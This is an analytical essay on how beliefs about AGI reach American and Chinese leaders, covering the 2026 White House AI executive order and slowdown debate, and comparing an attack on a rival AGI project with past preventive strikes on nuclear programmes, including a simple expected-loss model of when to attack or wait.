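In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing the most advanced AI development, because AI that improves itself might arrive sooner than most institutions expected. On 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company over the dangers of AI, Amodei said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. His rivals Altman and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, publicly agreed.

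Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying that he wanted to stay ahead of China. Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House science council, wrote that if the companies didn't want superintelligence built, they could simply agree among themselves not to build it, Superville and Tang report.

Sacks had a point, since the companies were choosing to build what they were warning about. But any company that stopped alone would fall behind the others, and an agreement among them might break competition law unless the government approved it. If they all stopped, Chinese developers could still overtake them. Coxon hoped that Chinese developers would also choose to be more careful, and said that cooperating on a mutual slowdown should be easy. Amodei had written in January that he was generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, except possibly on biological weapons. He had also called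 it an "existential imperative" to keep the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead, so Trump could agree with everything Amodei had written there and still refuse him.

The companies had always found it easier to raise the sense of rivalry than to lower it. Politicians in both parties already distrusted China, and a race justified data centres and growth, which Trump wanted anyway. A slowdown would have required him to give up some of that growth and either trust Beijing or accept a smaller lead. Some of the companies' money also still went towards opposing a slowdown. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz had launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". OpenAI says it doesn't direct the fund, and Anthropic backs a rival one that favours safety rules.

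September was an imperfect test of whether companies can calm a government. Amodei and Altman asked Trump to fear AI itself more than China, without claiming that China was harmless, and he had already said that he did not fear extinction. A president who took the risk of losing control of AI more seriously might have responded differently. Congress was more receptive. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, cited the chief executives in calling for action to slow development. Mike Johnson, the Speaker, wanted to bring the companies together to agree on guardrails, though he also worried about losing America's edge over China.

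By the beginning of October, the leaders of six large American technology companies had signed a voluntary accord. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes it as a response to concerns about AI. With the accord, Trump could respond to public worry without slowing AI development or making a deal with Xi. The companies had to police themselves, as Sacks had told them to, but each still had to worry about the other five and about China.

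## How do beliefs about AGI reach a head of state?

Leaders can't test AI models themselves, so their beliefs about AGI depend on whom they listen to. An American president hears from a small, changing group of officials and from company heads who can phone him. Outsiders know roughly who advises Xi Jinping, but almost nothing about what his advisers tell him. In both countries, the people who understand AI best usually have little direct contact with the leader who would order an attack.

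### Who tells the president

The National Security Council is supposed to collect the views of soldiers, diplomats and spies and turn them into options for the president. In May 2025 Trump put Marco Rubio, who was already secretary of state, in charge of it and cut its staff sharply. The council seems to have had only a small part in AI policy since then. The June 2026 order on testing AI models, printed in the Federal Register, doesn't include the national security adviser among the officials it names to design the tests.

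Trump's main adviser on AI, at least on paper, is now Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. David Sacks left the job of AI czar in spring 2026 to become an outside adviser. On 19 September, Trump promised to appoint an "AI czar" and create an "AI force", but explained neither (*Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details*, 2026). Two weeks later he chose Clayton, who will lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026).

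Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he had been intelligence director for less than three months. He oversees the president's daily intelligence briefing and the spy agencies' joint formal estimates. If Trump asked how close China was to AGI, Clayton's analysts would write the answer. But Clayton says the president also wants his new task force to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence". He is therefore responsible both for keeping America ahead and for judging whether it is. He might be slow to report that China had caught up, or might exaggerate the danger if he wanted more money for the task force.

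The White House science office under Michael Kratsios and the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick also compete to shape AI policy, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). Commerce includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one of the few government bodies that test the newest models. Chris Fall was running the centre's technical meetings in June. The centre's findings go up through Lutnick, who is not a technical expert. People quoted in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said he once had a weak understanding of his department's responsibilities.

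The Pentagon, under Pete Hegseth, has more technical skill, mostly in the National Security Agency (NSA). The June order gave the NSA's director the job of deciding which models are powerful enough to need special testing.

Company heads can bypass this process. Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the industry's voluntary safety accord at the state dinner for Xi in September, a source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. He pitched the idea that evening and then drafted the text, according to reports cited by Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The companies signed it at the White House the following Tuesday, faster than most officials could get a proposal of their own through the government. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

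### The order Trump almost didn't sign

The June order shows how a warning reaches a president. In spring 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, worried about what such a model could do to banks. He raised this with Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who was receptive although she doesn't usually deal with AI. He also thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly, which started a turf fight (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*).

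By early May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. The draft order was much milder. It explicitly ruled out compulsory licences, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Companies could choose to show the government their models up to 90 days before release.

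Two senior officials told Politico that Trump's advisers had split into three camps, according to *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Sacks and Hegseth both feared China but drew opposite conclusions. Sacks wanted as little regulation as possible so that American companies could stay ahead. Hegseth wanted tighter barriers around models like Mythos to keep China from getting hold of them, Raw Story reports. Bessent and Wiles wanted light rules and an early look at new models.

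Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already on planes, according to Lawfare. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated he wouldn't oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licence and that a later president could make it compulsory, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), which cites Politico.

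Accounts differ about who else reached the president. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk both spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk said Trump called him only after deciding not to sign, and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026). Trump explained the decision to reporters by saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, while one of Axios's sources said he "just hates regulation".

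Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross then revived the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told officials that their models kept getting more powerful and that the White House couldn't put this off forever. Aides worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the phone. They cut the 90 days to 30 and changed little else. Trump decided that enough of the industry supported the order, and signed it the next day.

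The warning about Mythos got through to Trump because it was concrete and came from people he trusted. Bessent could point to a model that already existed and to banks that it might damage. Someone warning that China was two years from a decisive advantage would have no existing model or threatened banks to point to. Even so, one phone call from a sceptic seems to have been enough to stop the order for twelve days, and restarting it required the companies' consent.

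The order also did little to improve what Trump hears about AGI. Its classified tests measure how well a model can hack, not whether it can automate AI research, which matters more for an intelligence explosion. The tests also depend on American developers volunteering their models, so he wouldn't learn much from them about secret Chinese ones. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that the order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws, while the offices with most of the government's cyber expertise got consulting roles.

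The policy didn't stay voluntary for long, because within two weeks Lutnick had imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its Fable and Mythos models offline. Amazon had already raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent, but it was hard to tell how disinterested the warning was, since Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells its own AI models. Officials finished the details of the voluntary scheme in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that they still hadn't published them in September. A Chinese analyst trying to work out how much control Washington has over its AI companies would have found this confusing.

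### Who tells Xi

The most visible Chinese channel is the Politburo study session, where a specialist lectures, the members discuss the subject, and Xi closes with a speech. Gao Wen, a Peking University computer scientist best known for his work on video compression, lectured at the first session on AI in October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured in April 2025. Neither came from a company trying to build AGI. Xinhua published Xi's conclusions but not the lectures, so outsiders don't know whether either man mentioned superintelligence.

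Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* interprets Xi's 2018 speech as a blueprint that assumed an ambition to build AGI, though he didn't use the term. Foreign analysts don't have the text of Gao's lecture, which might settle the matter, so the interpretation rests mainly on Xi's calls for China to lead in theory and control key technologies. He would also make those calls if he only wanted AI to improve manufacturing.

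Party commissions handle much of the work between sessions. Xi chairs the ones on national security, cyberspace and the armed forces. The science and technology commission, which the Party created in 2023, coordinates the ministries. Its head is reportedly Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who talked about brakes at Davos. The ministries probably give these commissions different pictures of AI. The industry ministry wants growth, the internet regulator worries about what chatbots say, and the Ministry of State Security looks for foreign plots.

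Some scientists and founders have had direct contact with China's leaders. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University who has warned that AI could threaten humanity, exchanged letters with Xi in 2024, although the published reply is about education. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek attended separate meetings with Premier Li Qiang and Xi. He spoke at the meeting with Li, but Xinhua didn't list him among the speakers at the one with Xi. Neither Liang nor Xi has said that Liang ever told Xi what he thinks AGI will do.

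Think tanks also bring ideas from abroad. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* draws on earlier dialogue sessions and covers AGI and military AI as well as safety. Di Dongsheng, a scholar in frequent contact with ministries, says Americans pursue AI like a quest for divine enlightenment and fear that China will reach "the singularity" first. This describes some people in San Francisco quite well, but it doesn't describe President Trump, who talks about riches and products. An official who relied on Di's description to understand the White House would think Trump much more frightened of Chinese AGI than he has ever sounded.

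Military officers have their own sources of ideas about AGI. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article on how AGI would change war. Its translator explains that the newspaper's editors check its contents against the Party's positions. But the article appeared on page 7, in a forum for military ideas, so it shows only that officers are allowed to discuss AGI, not that their commanders have reached a conclusion about it.

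### What the Chinese military saw in AlphaGo

Xiao's doctoral dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), provides the best evidence on how a foreign company's AI shapes beliefs about a foreign state. Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to study the effect of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beating a human champion at Go in 2016. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which combines comparison cases to estimate what would have happened without the event. The number of Chinese military publications on military AI rose well above that estimate. Xiao calls AlphaGo's win a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

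Xiao read the publications closely and found that Chinese military writers saw DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power, although DeepMind was a London laboratory with an American parent company. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), the PLA took AlphaGo's victory in a board game as proof that AI could be used in wargames. Another DeepMind program inspired a later Chinese system called AlphaWar.

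This evidence is about researchers, who may have wanted funding for their own projects, and it doesn't show what Xi believed. But their assumption was natural for people in their position. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, describes how China encourages its armed forces and state-owned arms makers to work closely with civilian companies. An officer used to that system could easily assume that America's works the same way. Americans make a similar assumption about China, with more basis in official Chinese policy. *Red Lines* (2026) describes a Communist Party that "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and uses Chinese AI as an instrument of power.

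Patell and Guest warn against overestimating the ties between Washington and its AI companies. A leader who made that mistake would set p too high in the rule for attacking. Suppose a Chinese leader thinks an American company has a 30 per cent chance of building something that could give its owner a decisive advantage, and a 30 per cent chance of handing it over to the government if it does. Then p is 0.09, and with the other numbers from the earlier example, an attack averts an expected loss of 3.6, just below the 4 he would lose in the milder war. If he assumes that the company is part of the government, p is 0.3 and an attack averts an expected loss of 12.

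### How a warning changes on the way up

Vague words are one reason a leader may end up with a different belief from the expert who briefed him. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. If an estimate called a decisive Chinese advantage a "serious possibility", a president couldn't tell whether to attack. In the example with the costlier war, he should attack only if p is above 0.375, and the odds Kent's colleagues gave fell on both sides of that threshold.

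Officials who could ask better questions keep leaving. Axios reported in June 2026 that Sriram Krishnan, one of the architects of Trump's AI policy, was about to leave, along with Cairncross's head of policy. Those who stay may not manage to convey their concerns to the president. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails. The article appeared in the same week that Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI.

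Presidents also differ in what persuades them. Biden relied heavily on his staff, but his aide Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that Biden became more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI is the villain. Trump listens to business people and cares whether the industry agrees. Xi has spent years punishing officials for disloyalty, so a scientist who thought China's AI strategy was a mistake might hesitate to tell him.

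These channels can also calm a leader. When computer failures hit Microsoft, banks, air traffic control and the NSA in November 2026, politicians in both parties feared a secret foreign attack. Clayton told Congress that his agencies had seen no sign of one (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). He and his colleagues blamed new AI capabilities, old equipment and a rush of security updates. A less careful answer, given when tensions were higher, could have started a crisis.

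### A true warning and a false one

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. Albert Einstein signed it because Roosevelt knew of him. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, delivered it in October, after war had broken out in Europe. Roosevelt agreed that the warning required action and set up a committee, whose first grant for experiments was $6,000. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was practical, but the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, locked their report in his safe. The army took charge of the project in 1942, three years after Einstein signed the letter.

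Szilard was right that an atomic bomb was possible, but the German programme never came close to building one. Likewise, when a leader hears that AGI is possible and that a rival is racing to build it, a scientist who is an authority on the first claim may know very little about the second.

The American intelligence estimate on Iraq in October 2002 failed in the other direction. Written in about three weeks, it stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Both conclusions were wrong. Much of the biological case came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA hadn't been able to question properly. The nuclear case depended heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The Energy Department's experts, who knew the most about uranium centrifuges, thought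 the tubes were probably for rockets, but other agencies overruled them and their dissent had little effect. President Bush had been moving towards war for months, so the estimate did more to justify his decision than to cause it.

Chips could be harder to interpret than the tubes were. Experts could compare the tubes' size and thickness with what a centrifuge needs. An analyst looking at satellite photographs of a Chinese data centre could estimate how much electricity it used and perhaps how many chips it held, but the same chips can train an AGI or answer schoolchildren's homework questions.

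## What did past leaders decide about rivals' nuclear programmes?

Most leaders who thought about attacking a rival's nuclear programme decided not to. Israel and the United States have each attacked more than one programme, but no state has made a peacetime attack on the programme of a rival that already had nuclear weapons. These decisions are the nearest precedent for an attack on an AGI project, because leaders had to judge whether to risk war over a weapon their rival had not yet finished.

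### The Soviet bomb

Until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States could have attacked the Soviet programme without fear of nuclear retaliation. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if Americans were truly realistic, they would destroy the atomic weapons programme of any country they didn't fully trust. President Truman did not adopt the idea.

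In early 1950 a group of officials led by Paul Nitze wrote the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy. They believed the Kremlin meant to dominate the world and would soon become much more dangerous. The CIA forecast that the Soviet stockpile would grow from between 10 and 20 bombs in mid-1950 to 200 in mid-1954, according to the National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68*. These beliefs gave the officials a strong motive for fighting sooner rather than later.

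Nitze's group rejected preventive war anyway. It thought American bombs would badly hurt the Soviet Union without making it surrender, and that the Soviet army could still take most of Europe and Asia. In the rule for attacking, s was low and C was high. The group also thought that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and that a decent international order would be hard to rebuild afterwards. It made an exception for preempting a Soviet attack that was already on its way. Otherwise it wanted the United States and its allies to rearm quickly.

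Some officers still wanted to strike. In September 1950 the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a journalist that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to. President Eisenhower also had doubts about waiting. In September 1953, a month after the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force Americans to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best available moment. In the summer of 1954, though, he asked his officers what anyone would do with a ruined country stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and by August he was telling reporters that he wouldn't listen to anyone who seriously proposed preventive war.

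Eisenhower's private note was more alarming than anything he said in public. In it, he was thinking through an option that he soon rejected, but a Soviet spy who read it might have concluded that war was coming.

### Two presidents and China's bomb

John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson faced the same Chinese programme within a year of each other, with many of the same advisers. Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would become more aggressive, and doubted that the threat of retaliation would deter Mao Zedong. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how Kennedy's officials examined options that included using tactical nuclear weapons against China's facilities and sending saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop the programme or at least let the Americans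 do it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

Johnson worried less about China's programme. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, he and his senior advisers agreed to let the test happen rather than attack without provocation. A State Department study had concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the real balance of power, because the United States could destroy China and China could not do the same. The study also warned that an attack might miss some of the facilities and would only delay the programme.

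Whitlark, in *All Options on the Table*, argues that leaders' beliefs explain such differences better than the balance of power does. Her book compares American presidents and Israeli prime ministers facing programmes in China, North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria. She set out the theory a few years earlier in an article that Volpe (2018) reviews in *Article Review 91*. Whitlark separates considering an attack, which means asking the national security agencies for plans and feasibility studies, from ordering one. In her theory, a leader doesn't consider attacking if he thinks both that nuclear weapons generally make states cautious and that he can deter this particular rival. Kennedy believed neither. Whitlark calls Johnson a "weak optimist" who believed both, at least at first.

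Volpe admires the research but doubts parts of it. Johnson had little need to order studies of an attack, because Kennedy had already ordered them. Johnson may have read them and decided it was too late to stop China, a conclusion he could have reached without being optimistic. After the Chinese test, he also set up a committee of outside advisers under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, and its options included destroying China's nuclear forces. George H. W. Bush's administration is another case that fits the research poorly. Several of its officials, including Dick Cheney, strongly feared the spread of nuclear weapons, but officials refused to discuss using force against North Korea because they thought even talking about it could spoil their diplomacy.

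Nobody knows what Kennedy would have done, because he died eleven months before the test. Whitlark's evidence therefore explains why one president asked for plans better than it shows that either president would have used them. Even so, it suggests that the decision to attack an AGI project would depend heavily on who was in office. A president who shared David Sacks's doubts about a rapid takeoff would probably never ask the Pentagon for options.

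Kennedy's fears were also exaggerated. China did not start a nuclear war after it got the bomb, and Nixon visited Beijing within eight years.

### Moscow threatens Beijing

By 1969 China had tested atomic and hydrogen bombs, though it had few ways of delivering them to Soviet cities. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. American officials made clear that they would disapprove, and the story soon reached the press.

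China's leaders took the threat of a Soviet attack seriously. They met the Soviet premier at Beijing airport in September and agreed to hold border talks. In October most of them left the capital, in case the talks were a cover for an attack. Fuhrmann counts this as a case in which Soviet leaders seriously considered striking, but they may only have been trying to frighten China into negotiating.

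If it was a bluff, it worked on a country that already had nuclear weapons, which is encouraging for supporters of MAIM. But the two armies had already been shooting at each other, and the Soviet Union had an enormous nuclear advantage. An American or Chinese leader who threatened a data centre today would have neither to make the threat convincing.

### The price of a war in Korea

In spring 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel could have given it enough plutonium for five or six bombs, and American intelligence thought it might already have one or two. Bill Clinton's defence secretary, William Perry, had the Pentagon draw up a plan to bomb the site. Perry later said the administration thought the programme was so dangerous that it was "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

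The Pentagon was confident that it could destroy the reactor, so s was high for the plutonium programme. C was also high, because North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces within range of the area around Seoul. Commanders told Clinton that a war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first three months. Clinton held back the strike and pursued sanctions, though North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. He was discussing whether to send more troops when former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang to report that North Korea would freeze the programme.

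The freeze lasted about eight years, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. North Korea's conventional artillery had been enough to make an attack look too destructive, even though Perry considered the danger very serious. China could do far more damage to the United States and its allies than North Korea could in 1994.

### Running the risk over Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the strongest evidence that a leader would accept a real chance of nuclear war to prevent a change in the balance of power. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and was secretly installing missiles in Cuba that could reach most of the United States. Many of Kennedy's advisers first wanted to bomb the missiles, and his military chiefs wanted to invade afterwards.

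Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down, and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. He later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that he had put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If he took the chance to be one in three and thought that one such war in ten would turn nuclear, he accepted an expected loss of about 3.3 from nuclear war, on the scale where nuclear war counts as 100. That is close to the loss from the milder war in the earlier example. If he thought that half of such wars would turn nuclear, the expected loss would be about 17, which is more than the loss from the worse war in that example.

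Kennedy also did not know that the Soviets had already sent tactical nuclear weapons to Cuba, which they might have used against an American invasion force. If he had taken his generals' advice, he would have run a much greater risk than he realised.

Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union a month earlier not to put offensive missiles in Cuba, so giving way would have badly damaged him politically at home and abroad. No American or Chinese leader has given a comparable public warning about AI. The Cuban crisis also shows that a leader can take a step short of attacking that makes war more likely, then wait for the other side to give in. This may tempt him more than a planned attack would.

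### Israel's two raids

Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, thought an Iraqi bomb could destroy his country. After Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, he said that if Israel had stood by, there would have been "another Holocaust". In the rule's terms, he put both u and L close to their limits.

The chief of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and the head of military intelligence had opposed the raid. France had supplied the reactor for civilian use, and international inspectors were monitoring it. But Begin faced an election in three weeks, and he doubted that his opponent would attack. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

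Experts still disagree about whether the attack worked. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards, but Saddam Hussein tried harder to build a bomb in secret. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a programme much larger than foreign intelligence agencies had suspected. The Belfer Center at Harvard warns that such attacks can push a programme into secrecy and give other countries a false sense of security.

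In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush's intelligence agencies were sure it was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush refused, and later wrote that the bombing would be easy but that attacking without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". He had already gone to war in Iraq on faulty intelligence about weapons.

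Olmert ordered the attack himself in September, and Israel did not officially acknowledge it until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to pretend that nothing important had happened, so he was under less pressure to retaliate. Someone who sabotaged an AGI project could also reduce the pressure to retaliate by staying silent, especially if the damage looked like an accident.

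### Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and killed several of its nuclear scientists in June 2025. The United States joined nine days later, dropping 14 huge bombs designed to reach underground sites. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When a reporter reminded Trump of this, he said he didn't care what his intelligence director had told Congress, because he thought Iran was "very close" to having one. Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving notice, and nobody was hurt.

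Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites reports of an early American military assessment that the strikes may have delayed a bomb by only a few months. The Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years. International inspectors thought Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade when the war began, and could not confirm afterwards where it was.

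At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger campaign that began by killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time Iran struck back across the Gulf and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had named the closing of the strait as a consequence American leaders would have to weigh. The first war had not settled the matter, since the second came only eight months later, though by then the attackers also had aims well beyond nuclear facilities.

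Trump's decisions are the most useful evidence about a leader who could face a similar decision about AI. He attacked Iran on his own judgement that the danger was close, against the view of his intelligence agencies, and seems to have expected few bad consequences. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and Israel had already badly damaged its air defences.

### When do states attack?

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) listed attacks from 1941 to 2000 on the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons, along with cases where a state seriously considered attacking. They counted a case as serious if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised an attack, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private. They then tested which features of the two states involved were associated with attacking or seriously considering it.

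A history of violent conflict between the two countries was strongly associated with attacks. Its estimated coefficient was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, and another team got the same result in 2020 by rerunning the original code on the original data. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the association is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The rerun confirms the calculations but doesn't show that past conflict causes attacks. States already at war bomb many kinds of target, and Fuhrmann notes that Iraq hit Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry.

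States are also more likely to consider attacking dictatorships. Every non-nuclear country whose nuclear facilities were attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies also considered building the bomb. Leaders seem to expect dictators to use the bomb more recklessly, which would raise u. If AI follows the same pattern, the United States is more likely to consider attacking a Chinese project than China is to consider attacking an American one.

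States have planned attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes much more often than they have carried them out in peacetime. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, found only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Fuhrmann also lists many plans that were never carried out. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, partly because Indian officials feared international condemnation. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant, and the United States refused.

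In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps used their results to predict that an attack on Iran was less likely than the media suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a war with it. The prediction held until the attacks of June 2025. By then Israel and Iran had twice exchanged direct fire, so the condition behind the prediction had changed. A fight over Taiwan could change relations between the United States and China in the same way.

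### Is an AGI project like a nuclear programme?

The biggest difference is that both countries leading in AI already have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack less likely than the 2010 study would suggest. Iraq did fire missiles at nuclear-armed Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but a war was already under way and the missiles missed.

Nuclear weapons do not stop every attack, however. In *Tempting Fate*, Avey reports sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010. The non-nuclear side often started the conflict, as Egypt and Syria did against Israel in 1973. Avey argues that it could fight because it kept its aims limited and avoided threatening the other side's survival. A leader planning to bomb one data centre might reason the same way. That reasoning would be much weaker if he also attacked military networks, since his rival might think he was trying to disable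 its nuclear forces. Avey also finds that powerful states have to be more careful than weak ones because they look more dangerous, and both the United States and China are very powerful.

AGI's danger is also less clear. After Hiroshima, every leader knew what an atomic bomb would do to a city and had to guess only what its owner would do with it. Nobody has seen AI give a country a decisive advantage, so many leaders will doubt that it can. But a leader who is convinced that it can has less reason for restraint than Johnson had. Johnson could let China build a bomb because he expected American weapons to deter China from using it, whereas a leader who feared a decisive advantage could not rely on deterrence.

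A rival's progress is harder to judge in AI than in nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think rivals can probably still see each other's projects fairly well, because training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. If it did, one leader might miss a dangerous project, while another might assume the worst, as Washington did about Iraq in 2002.

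Civilian use gives an AGI project only limited protection. Osirak and Bushehr were both officially civilian, and both were attacked. But a large data centre is more useful than either was, since businesses and hospitals may depend on it every day. Destroying it would hurt far more people and be harder to justify to the rest of the world.

An AGI project would also be harder to stop than a nuclear programme. Attackers have had most success when a programme depended on one facility, as Iraq's and Syria's did. During the Second World War the Allies repeatedly attacked a Norwegian plant because they thought Germany's atomic programme needed its heavy water. An AI company can spread its work across many data centres and keep copies of its models elsewhere, so an attack might destroy years' worth of chips and leave the AI intact. Taiwan's chip factories are more like the Norwegian plant, but the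 United States and China both depend on them.

On the other hand, cyberattacks are less conspicuous than bombing. The Stuxnet worm did not start a war, and a leader who would never bomb Shanghai might approve a similar attack on a training run. If the victim found out and retaliated, the leader could end up in a war he had not planned.

A nuclear programme also has a recognisable end point. Sobek, Foster and Robison find that the risk of armed conflict rises before a state completes its weapon, while its rivals still have a chance to stop it. China's test in October 1964 largely settled Johnson's question of whether to attack its programme. AGI may have no such end point, so a president who decided against attacking one Chinese model might face the same decision again when the next one came out.

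## Does uncertainty about the stakes make leaders wait?

A leader who is unsure whether a rival's AGI project is dangerous usually has good reason to wait, as long as he expects to learn more while an attack could still work. He can still attack later, but he can't undo a war once he starts it. If he thinks his chance to stop the project is about to disappear, though, the same uncertainty may lead him to attack before he knows whether he needs to.

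### What waiting is worth

In economics, the "option value of waiting" is what someone gains by delaying a costly, irreversible act until more is known. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 now, but next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth $600 to the firm. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. The firm gives up a year's sales, but it avoids building a factory that would lose money.

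The same reasoning applies to war. The leader in the earlier example puts the chance that the project yields a decisive advantage (p) at 0.2, the chance that the advantage would be used harmfully (u) at 0.5, and the chance that an attack would succeed (s) at 0.8. He fears a loss (L) of 100. Suppose he can also wait for a clear sign of whether the project will yield a decisive advantage, and attack only if it will.

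| Choice | Expected loss if the war costs 4 | Expected loss if the war costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Never attack | 10 | 10 |
| Attack now | 6 | 17 |
| Wait for the sign, then attack | 2.8 | 5 |

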